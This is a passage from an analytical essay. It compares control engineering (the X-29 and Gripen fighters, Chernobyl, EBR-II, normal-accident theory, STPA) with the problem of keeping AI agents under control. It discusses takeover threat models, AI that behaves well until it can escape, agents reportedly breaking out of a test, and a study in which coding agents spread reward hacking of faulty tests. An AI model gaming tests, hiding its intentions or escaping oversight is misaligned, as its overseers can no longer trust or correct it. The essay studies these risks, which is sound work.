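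That calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If designers put the same mistake in every channel, the channels fail together and voting can't catch the error. Stein called such mistakes "generic faults", and they are a form of common cause failure. To guard against them, the makers of the Airbus A320 used two brands of processor and had separate teams write the software in different programming languages. AI developers face a similar problem if they use one copy of a model to check another, because both copies have the same faults from training.

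### The Gripen crashes

On 2 February 1989 a prototype of the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot survived with minor injuries. An unstable oscillation caused the crash, in which the controls had saturated, meaning they had reached the limit of what they could deliver. The Gripen was about half as unstable as the X-29. Saab redesigned the control program.

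On 8 August 1993 the same pilot was flying another Gripen at a festival in Stockholm. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation, reconstructed what happened. Coming out of a slow turn at about 270 metres, the pilot briefly pushed the stick fully to the right. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, and he corrected. The control surfaces were now moving at their maximum speed and falling behind the stick, so the aircraft responded late and each correction made the swings larger. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The computer also needed those surfaces to keep the aircraft stable, and there was not enough movement left for both.

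The Gripen became uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after it left the turn. The pilot pushed the stick fully forward, which had no effect, and ejected unharmed. The aircraft came down on an island in the city. About 15 people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

The aircraft had a warning for saturated controls, but engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. By the time this warning appeared, the pilot no longer had enough control authority to recover. At a growth rate of about 3 per second, half the X-29's, the formula above shows that a one-second delay in responding leaves only 5 per cent of the recoverable region.

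The pilot also could not feel the danger coming. Statens haverikommission described the aircraft's handling as essentially binary: normal until, without warning, it "falls over the edge". The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the onset of such oscillations as "cliff-like" when controls reach their limits. Stein had found the same pattern in a simulation of the X-29. Small commands produced ordinary responses, but once the controls were moving as fast as they could, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge.

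Saab's engineers had known that a pilot could lose the aircraft this way. They judged the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would steer like that, and the pilots' manual did not cover the behaviour. The investigators thought this judgement reasonable, but said Saab should have analysed the problem more deeply given what it knew about saturated controls. Saab had also approved the aircraft's handling based largely on simulators, in which pilots used the stick more gently than in flight. In one comparison, a pilot's stick activity measured 24 in the air and 7 in the simulator.

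FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994) reports that a parliamentary commission thought the government should have told parliament more clearly about the problems with the control system before the first crash.

After two crashes, Saab fixed the problem by giving the pilot less control. According to FlightGlobal, it added filters that limit the effect of stick movements when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed. In later notes, Stein calls the redesign successful and records that Saab had delivered 30 aircraft by 1996. An optimist can fairly count this as engineers learning from failure, but they learned where the limit was and did not remove it. The control surfaces could still move only so fast, and the new program stopped the pilot from demanding more.

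### Flying safely within the limits

The X-29 is good evidence that people can control a very unstable machine if they know its limits and respect them. Stein counted 374 test flights without incident, and NASA's total is 436, including a final series of 60 in 1992. Engineers still monitored the margin despite the relief from the specification. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests* describes how, in early flights, they used data radioed to the ground to calculate the control loop's response, so they could compare the actual aircraft with their predictions.

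The record is still short by airliner standards. With 436 flights and no losses, the rule of three used earlier gives 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a loss was below about 1 in 145 per flight. That may be acceptable for a research aircraft with a test pilot and an ejection seat. For airliners, manufacturers have preferred to avoid unstable designs. The A320 flies by computer but is not aerodynamically unstable, and Boeing designers told Stein that they did not expect to build an unstable airliner unless it was supersonic. A stable design is a form of inherent safety because it leaves far more room for mistakes in the controller.

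### What the theory assumes

The calculations above depend on a known model. Engineers could work out the X-29's growth rate from its shape, weight and speed, but nobody can use an AI agent's design to predict how quickly its activity will grow.

Some quantities are simple enough for the equation to be useful. Suppose agents start copies of themselves and their number doubles every 10 minutes, so *p* is about 0.069 per minute. If the operators can shut down 1,000 agents a minute, the point of no return is about 14,400 agents. If they need 30 minutes to notice and respond, those 30 minutes must start while there are fewer than about 1,800 agents. If the number doubles every 5 minutes instead, that limit falls to about 110. These numbers are invented, but operators could measure the real ones.

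Operators can also use the equation more easily to show that they have lost control than to show that they still have it. They can tell that a process is beyond recovery if they know its minimum growth rate and know that it has passed the *U*/*p* for that rate. Showing that it is recoverable requires knowing its maximum growth rate and being sure that they have counted all of it, which is much harder when the process involves AI agents.

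Designers can account for all of a system's behavior only if they can measure its state. The X-29 aircraft had three sets of sensors that measured its motion many times a second, and their readings could be checked against one another. Developers of AI agents can record the commands an agent sends and the computing power it uses on their own machines, but they have no comparable way to measure what it is trying to do or to detect copies running somewhere they don't know about. Their monitors also miss things, as Anthropic's did in its simulated attacks.

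Finally, the theory assumes that the process does not plan. In *x*′ = *px* − *u*, the growth rate does not depend on whether anyone is about to intervene, and the process cannot reduce *U*. The X-29 would pitch up just as fast whether or not its engineers were watching, but an agent that expects to be corrected may act differently beforehand.

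## The view that some designed systems escape their designers

Engineers could estimate the X-29's limits with a short calculation because they had a good model of how it flew. Some people think nobody will have such a model of certain systems in time, so the designers will sometimes lose control however careful they are. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this about nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, make a far more drastic version of the argument about AI.

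### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. A reading on another instrument made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The stuck valve was a minor fault on its own, but it led to a disaster because the light was misleading and the operators had been trained to worry about too much water.

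In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains both properties. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways, so that operators can't see or immediately understand what is happening. *Tight coupling* means the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly changes the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely spreads before somebody fixes it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought the serious trouble came from systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants.

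The formula for a delayed correction, e^(−*p*τ), helps to show why combining tight coupling with interactive complexity is so bad, though Perrow did not put it this way. Tight coupling raises the growth rate *p* because trouble spreads faster. Interactive complexity raises the delay τ because people need longer to work out what is wrong. If *p*τ is 1, about 37 per cent of the region remains after the delay. If *p* and τ both double, *p*τ becomes 4 and less than 2 per cent remains.

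Perrow argued that better training does not solve the problem of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity means the people on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves them no time for that, so they must carry out rehearsed orders. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well.

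He called such accidents "normal" because the potential for them is part of the system, even if they are rare. He illustrated this with the line "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," quoted in Ohio University's *Book Review*.

Perrow also argued that added safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the others. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also make people bolder. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets, and managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed. The first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. Perrow concluded that people should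 not build such a system if an accident in it would be catastrophic enough.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

A group of researchers in California, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, thought some organisations were evidence against Perrow. On the flight deck of an aircraft carrier, crews launch and land jets at short intervals among fuel and weapons, yet disasters are rare. The researchers studied two carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which they called high-reliability organisations. They credited these organisations' safety records to agreement that safety comes first, constant learning and plenty of overlap between people's jobs. On a carrier, for example, at least three people share control over how the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing jet, is set. Crews also seemed to have managed the combination Perrow thought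 impossible, since they worked under a strict chain of command but even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited their effects on one another and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The researchers visited in peacetime, when a carrier can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. They themselves wrote that the people they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The sailor's authority is also limited to aborting a landing, and he does not have to steer anything.

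This reply defends Perrow's theory against a counterexample, but the theory becomes circular if we call a system loosely coupled because it has been safe. No safe system could then count against the theory. Dulac and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by pointing to features that anyone can check in advance, such as sectors and spacing. Perrow himself thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. So designers have some choice about whether a system is the kind he feared.

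An AI agent that can read email, change software, spend money and instruct other agents connects systems that used to be separate, and it can act on all of them within seconds. Developers can loosen these connections by giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, limiting how much it can do per minute or delaying payments by an hour. These limits make the agent less useful, so customers may press developers to remove them.

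### Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote that reply with two others, thinks Perrow was right about complexity and coupling but too pessimistic about what engineers can do. He considered mainly one remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also use a less hazardous material, separate parts that do not need to touch, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. They can even prepare for accidents they have not foreseen, as a shipbuilder does by providing lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

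Leveson also separates reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because unfolding the legs produced a brief false signal that the software processed as a landing, shutting down the engines while the craft was still above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified, and extra copies of the same software would have made the same error.

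In Leveson's model, STAMP, an accident happens when nobody enforces a constraint that keeps the system safe. For the lander, one such constraint was that the engines must not stop before touchdown. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government agency, observes a process through sensors and acts on it through motors, orders or rules. It also relies on some picture of the process. It can lose control because that picture is wrong, because information arrives late or because nothing carries out its commands. The associated method, STPA, has four steps:

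1. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
3. They go through the commands and ask when giving one, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous.
4. They work out how each dangerous case could arise.

In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues applied this method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They compiled a table of prompts that help engineers find ways for AI to break each part of a control loop, and tried it out on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The method suits AI in one respect, because it does not require anything to malfunction. They note that the AIs in a system might all operate exactly as their developers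 trained them to and still put the system in a hazardous state.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one simple control structure and left out systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training and systems that no single controller oversees. They did not try to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, and they call it an open question whether the method would work for AI as capable as people. Their work is good support for the view that engineers can find and close many of the gaps in how today's agents are controlled, but it leaves out most of the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

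### Grown, not crafted

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a *superintelligence*, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. Their first premise is that developers grow AI models rather than craft them. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that they compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

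They add that training a model to succeed at tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program acts to protect its queen. Developers reward the results they can see, but several different goals may produce the same results during training. Evolution, for example, selected people for survival and reproduction, and people developed a taste for ice cream.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* offers examples from current systems. In one, Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk said that adjusting the instructions had not worked and that the problem lay in the underlying model. This is good evidence that a developer can fail to steer a model, the third of the four senses of "we designed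 it" set out earlier. xAI could still have switched Grok off, so the case is not evidence of a failure to stop a model.

Clara Collier, a magazine editor who also worries about superintelligence, doubts that the way developers make models matters much to the argument. In *More Was Possible* (2025), she points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. She adds that growing a model from human writing may make it more like us. For instance, when chatbots flatter people into dependence, the motive is easy to understand, since flattery keeps customers coming back. I think she is right that the case for extinction can't rest entirely on models being "grown". But the fact that they are grown still undermines the optimists' claim that designers can predict a system's behaviour because they know its parts.

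### Reactors, space probes and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence with three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to survive. They draw four difficulties from nuclear reactors: the process amplifies itself, it can move faster than its operators can react, the margin between useful and disastrous operation is narrow, and running at useful power brings complications.

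Their online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, illustrates these with the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. It had no containment building, and one of its control rods was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. Fermi predicted which withdrawal of the rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the reactor down. Each generation of the chain reaction was only 0.06 per cent larger than the one before. At around 0.65 per cent, the reaction would have grown too fast for anyone to control. Fermi also kept the power very low, avoiding complications that arise in reactors powerful enough to be profitable.

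Yudkowsky and Soares think Fermi was safe because he understood the reaction, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They expect AI to amplify itself by helping to build smarter AI. They accept that this would eventually reach physical limits, but note that a supernova has limits too and still vaporises nearby planets, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*. They agree with Wiener about speed, and add that computer chips switch far faster than brain cells fire. A small gain in ability might be all that separates an AI that its developers can contain from one that can break out.

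Space probes pose a different problem because engineers can't reach them for repairs after launch. NASA had prepared for this by designing the Viking 1 Mars lander to receive new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to help its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. In computer security, defenders face opponents who search for the one case nobody thought of. With a superintelligence, the opponent could be the system the defenders are trying to contain.

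### Only one attempt

The argument that people get only one attempt runs as follows:

1. Before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, people can survive its failures and learn from them.
2. After that point, a bad enough failure leaves nobody to learn from it.
3. Developers can therefore test their methods safely only on the weaker AI.
4. The stronger AI differs from anything they tested, if only because it has a real opportunity to take over.
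5. So their methods must work the first time in conditions they could not test.

*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a supplement that explains step 4 with an example in which you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. You could make him mock dictator of a town first, but the townspeople could still remove him, so you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army.

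The argument does not depend on AI improving suddenly. Experiments on weaker AI can be useful, but on this view they leave a gap that only a theory can bridge. The comparison with space probes is, if anything, too mild, because a space agency that loses a probe can pay for another try, as Adler notes in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What high-reliability engineers need

Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt. In his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes a sensor that colleagues at his former firm built for the Parker Solar Probe. It worked inside the Sun's outer atmosphere, although they could not test it there beforehand. Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes"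 made by otherwise smart people. Byrnes thinks that AI needs those practices but that nobody yet knows how to apply them.

Engineers first need a full specification of what the system should do in every situation that matters. For a sensor, this might be a measurement every few milliseconds, with noise below a set limit. Nobody can write the equivalent for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value lies in doing things its owners have not thought of. Today's agents are an easier case, and developers already write long documents on how their models should behave. Developers can also specify what an agent must not do. Byrnes replies that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If developers instead rely on the AI to follow the spirit of the list, a long list has little advantage over "don't do bad things".

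A commenter on the essay suggests using Leveson's method here because it asks engineers to specify unwanted outcomes and the states that lead to them. The method works best for requirements about the agent's surroundings. Developers can require that an agent never hold the password to a payment system and check this without understanding the model, but they have no comparable check for a requirement that it never deceive anyone.

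Engineers also need to know the environment where the system will work, including its temperatures, vibrations and likely attackers. An agent that edits one company's code on an isolated computer has a fairly well-defined environment. An agent on the open web may encounter almost any text, including text written to mislead it. Byrnes distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in new ones. A car might complete 99.99 per cent of its trips on a warm, dry indoor track but fail to complete most trips at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that developers may make language models very reliable at particular tasks, but notes that nobody has made one that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

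The biggest gap is the lack of a theory that predicts how the whole system performs from the properties of its parts. Engineers use tests to check such a theory. When Grauer compared the X-29's control loops with Bode's law, the numbers agreed to several digits, and a mismatch would have shown that engineers had missed something. AI developers can measure how often an agent fails a test, but they have no theory that predicts the failure rate from the AI model's parameters. A good score may mean that the agent is safe, or only that the test left out the dangerous situations.

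### Whether weaker systems allow enough practice

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote the non-review. He accepts that AI may one day be able to cause a catastrophe, but doubts that this will come as a single test. In his version of the story, an AI called Bob does an intern's work, then a manager's, then a mayor's, and many versions of Bob come and go before anyone puts one in charge of a country. To surprise everyone, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak expects increasingly large failures along the way. If disaster still happens, he writes, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

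Kraus likewise sees no clear reason to expect a sharp boundary between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. He also thinks society would react before AI became that powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, in a world with no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds that combination implausible. The world has already had at least one public warning, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. But a warning helps only if people fix its cause, and one participant in Barak's discussion complained that developers patch each failure without fixing the underlying problem.

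Collier argues that the claim that there is only one attempt depends on AI improving very rapidly, an assumption she says gets two sentences in the book's introduction. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this, pointing out that Sable can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. The gap between safe tests and real power exists however fast AI improves, but slow progress gives people more chances to study how models change and makes each step across the gap smaller.

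The reactor comparison is weaker on this point because it assumes that AI improvement is self-amplifying, which is what it needs to prove. Physicists had measured how many further fissions each fission caused. To show that AI will run away in the same way, we would have to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and we can't get that number from a comparison with uranium. Fermi's work also partly supports the critics. His team built many smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction and used them to predict how large a working one had to be. Practice on weaker systems was very useful to him, but only because he knew from theory what to measure.

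### Where the three views part

The disagreement between Pinker and LeCun, Stein, and Yudkowsky and Soares comes down to four questions:

1. **Does the process slow itself down or speed itself up?** LeCun expects gradual progress, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to accelerate its own development.
2. **Can anyone see the point of no return and keep away from it?** Stein could calculate it for an aircraft. Perrow thought that operators of complex systems often learn where it was only afterwards.
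3. **Does the stop work, and in time?** Optimists count on brakes that engineers can improve after each failure, but a brake that works can still come too late.
4. **What changes when the system can anticipate being stopped?** Barak expects bad intentions to show while AI is still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to behave well until it no longer has to.

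## Does the process slow itself down or speed itself up?

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in a nuclear reactor, the nucleus releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape and others hit materials that absorb them, but the reaction continues if, on average, at least one splits another nucleus. Whether the reaction slows down or speeds up depends on the *multiplication factor*, *k*, which is the number of fissions (splittings) in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly 1, the power holds steady, and if it is above 1, the power grows.

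### Why a chain reaction can be slow enough to steer

Suppose *k* is 1.001, so each generation is a tenth of a per cent larger than the last. If a new neutron takes 0.0001 seconds to cause the next fission, there is time for 10,000 generations in a second. Over that second the power would grow by a factor of

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

The growth rate is *p* = (*k* − 1)/ℓ, where ℓ is the time between generations. Here the rate is 10 per second, which is too fast for an operator to control the reactor or for a motor to move a control rod in time.

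Real reactors are far slower because some neutrons arrive late. When uranium-235 splits, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come from the fragments, which release them an average of about 13 seconds later. The rest are *prompt* neutrons, which appear at once. At *k* = 1.001 the prompt neutrons can't keep the reaction going by themselves, because their multiplication factor is only 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945. The reaction can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive, so the power takes about a minute to grow by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

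If *k* rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. Engineers call this state *prompt critical*. At *k* = 1.0075, the power grows more than 10,000-fold in a second. This is why Fermi's first pile would have become uncontrollable at a growth of about 0.65 per cent per generation.

At that speed, a one-second delay in correction shrinks the recoverable region to less than a ten-thousandth of its size. Past prompt criticality, any control that an operator or a motor has to move is therefore too slow to stop the reaction, and only a change inside the reactor core can be quick enough. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately take them past this threshold. They can do this because the fuel weakens the reaction as it heats, which ends the burst within a fraction of a second.

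Heat also stabilises ordinary reactors. Reisch (2007), in *Nuclear Reactor Control*, calls the equations for the neutrons inherently unstable, but adds that the fuel and the material that slows the neutrons usually have a stabilising effect. As uranium fuel gets hotter, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting. In most water-cooled reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235. Hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so *k* falls. This is *damping*, negative feedback that limits growth, and it needs no sensor, motor or operator.

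### Chernobyl

The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lacked part of this protection. They used graphite to slow the neutrons, so the reaction did not depend on the water. The water carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so *k* rose. The increase in power then boiled more water, which raised the power further. Engineers say such a reactor has a positive *void coefficient*, where a void is a bubble of steam.

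According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), if all the water had turned to steam during routine operation, *k* would have risen by four to five times the delayed-neutron share, far beyond prompt critical. Yet the design documents gave the void coefficient as negative. That was true of a new core, which contained extra absorbers, but the designers let plants remove these as the fuel burned up.

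INSAG-7, the 1992 report, corrected the same safety advisers' account from 1986. The earlier account relied on Soviet experts, who laid almost all the blame on the operators. It was still the standard account when Stein cited Chernobyl in 1989.

On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were about to test whether a turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The reactor had spent about 11 hours at half power, and xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. At 00:28 the power dropped to 30 megawatts. The 1986 account blamed an operator, but later Soviet reports suggested that the control system had not worked properly. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but the staff got the power back up to only 200 and decided to run the test anyway.

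By then the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods to make up for the xenon. This broke a rule that required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought the rule was there so that they could balance the power between different parts of a very large core, and did not know that withdrawing rods also made the void coefficient more positive. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods left in the core was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes, so they probably did not know how low the number was. All eight cooling pumps were running, and the water was entering the core so close to boiling that a small increase in power could turn much of it to steam.

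When the test began, the four pumps powered by the turbine slowed down. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power had passed 530 megawatts, according to a timeline in NEI Magazine. According to the operating log, there were severe shocks and the control rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

The emergency rods probably made things worse. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its neutron-absorbing section, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so *k* rose there. The absorbers took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and as they entered at the top they did little to limit the reaction at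 the bottom, because the two halves of the core were by then running almost independently.

Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had the same type of reactor. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but did not. Plants also never adopted the limits he recommended on withdrawing rods. People apparently thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. The advisers wrote that these conditions "did appear in almost every detail" in the events before the accident.

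In 1992 the advisers withdrew most of the often repeated charge that the operators caused the disaster by turning off the safety systems. The staff had blocked the emergency core cooling with the chief engineer's permission, and the advisers thought this did not affect the accident. The staff had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have followed when the turbine stopped, but the plant's procedures required this at low power. In 1986 the advisers had said that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but they now thought it might have destroyed the reactor a little sooner, because it would have sent in the same rods. They still criticised the staff for changing the test on the spot and for leaving the core with so few rods in useful positions.

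Nobody knows for certain what started the final surge. The slowing pumps may have let steam spread through the core, or the rods may have set it off. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, argued in NEI Magazine that the rods were the cause. He wrote that the flow of water had fallen by only 10 per cent in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator had kept the power from rising. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the advisers also thought that inserting the rods was probably decisive. They added that the exact trigger did not matter much, since a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have caused almost the same accident.

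Engineers later made the emergency rods faster and gave operators a display of the margin. They also put up to 90 fixed absorbers back into each core and used fuel with more uranium-235. Both changes made the void coefficient less positive.

### A reactor that shut itself down

On 3 April 1986, 23 days before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho turned off the cooling pumps of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) while it was running at full power, and did not insert the control rods. EBR-II was a small power plant cooled by liquid sodium that produced about 20 megawatts of electricity. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden et al., 1987) describes how the engineers first bypassed the automatic shutdowns that respond to a loss of flow. After they turned off the pumps, the pumps coasted to a stop over about a minute and a half.

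With less sodium flowing past it, the core heated up and its metal parts expanded. More neutrons escape from an expanded core, so *k* fell below 1 and the chain reaction died away. Natural circulation of the sodium carried off the heat that fuel keeps producing after fission stops. Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the reactor, reports that the temperature rose briefly and settled near its normal level within ten minutes.

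Later the engineers repeated the experiment with a different failure. They left the main pumps running but stopped the flow of sodium that carried heat away to the steam generator. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42 degrees Celsius, which was enough to shut the reactor down.

They could predict that figure with one division. When a reactor goes from full power to zero, its fuel cools, which raises *k* again. In EBR-II, this effect came to 0.30 of the delayed-neutron share, and each degree Fahrenheit of warming at the inlet offset 0.004 of that share. Dividing 0.30 by 0.004 gives a temperature rise of 75 degrees Fahrenheit, or 42 degrees Celsius. The cooling effect was small because EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and so does not get very hot. Planchon and colleagues expected a reactor with the more common oxide fuel to do much less well.

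The damping had limits, as any control does. The team calculated that a control rod accidentally moving out of the core during the loss-of-flow test could "easily overpower" the feedback, so they cut the power to the motors that moved the rods. If the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed an emergency shutdown, or scram. The engineers kept one armed to respond to high temperature, but never needed it.

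Heat can also speed up a reaction. In 1955, engineers at the same laboratory shut off the coolant in an earlier reactor, EBR-I, to test its response to rising temperature. The reaction grew stronger as the core heated, and part of it melted.

### Damping that nobody can switch off

Chernobyl and EBR-II suggest that, in general, people, faults or power cuts can switch off damping that engineers have added, but not damping that is part of the process itself. An emergency rod needs a signal, a working mechanism and enough time, whereas metal expands whenever it gets hot, as it does in a runaway reactor.

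The rule needs one qualification, because people can lose built-in damping without switching it off. The operators at Chernobyl could not set the void coefficient directly, but they made it worse by withdrawing control rods, and the designers had already made it worse by letting plants remove absorbers. The engineers at EBR-II measured the feedback shortly before the final tests rather than trust old figures. They made small changes to the flow and the inlet temperature and watched how the power responded.

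The same two checks apply to AI agents: what would hold a process back if everybody stopped paying attention, and whether anyone has recently measured how strong that effect is. Researchers have begun to make these checks for cheating that spreads among agents and for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents that write software. Each programming problem included one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

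Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic system marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Each accepted cheat could therefore lead to more accepted cheats, which is positive feedback.

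No human had to start the process, either. A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

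To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, with no labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters in networks where the honest agents stayed silent rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

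Vaid does not give a multiplication factor, but a rise from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds implies that cheating grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round. This factor is above 1, but it overstates how well cheating spreads by copying. In the first of those rounds, about 21 of the agents free to choose (11 per cent) cheated, but only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat. Most of the early cheaters must have started for some other reason. Vaid found one such reason in a separate experiment, in which 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

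Cheating has to stop spreading once every agent is doing it, but the damage may be done by then. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the factor can be above 1 for one task and zero for another. A company that had tested only the second problem would have concluded that its agents were safe.

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. In networks where these agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12 per cent after three rounds, rather than 30 per cent. But this damping has to be added to the process, and its effect depends on timing. Vaid found that after a warning in a team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. Review did not solve the problem either. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats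 in the record also cheated.

Starting again with new agents worked better. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on their next problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. The cheating spread mostly through what agents could read, such as a team record or a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used in July. Operators can close these channels, but agents that share nothing can't build on one another's work.

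The choice of model was the closest thing to the metal fuel in EBR-II. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team made up only of such agents would have damping that did not depend on anyone posting a warning. But Vaid notes that in another study by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A model's honesty, like the void coefficient, may change with conditions, so developers need to measure it again for each new model and task.

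### AI that speeds up AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good described a much larger feedback loop in 1965. He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

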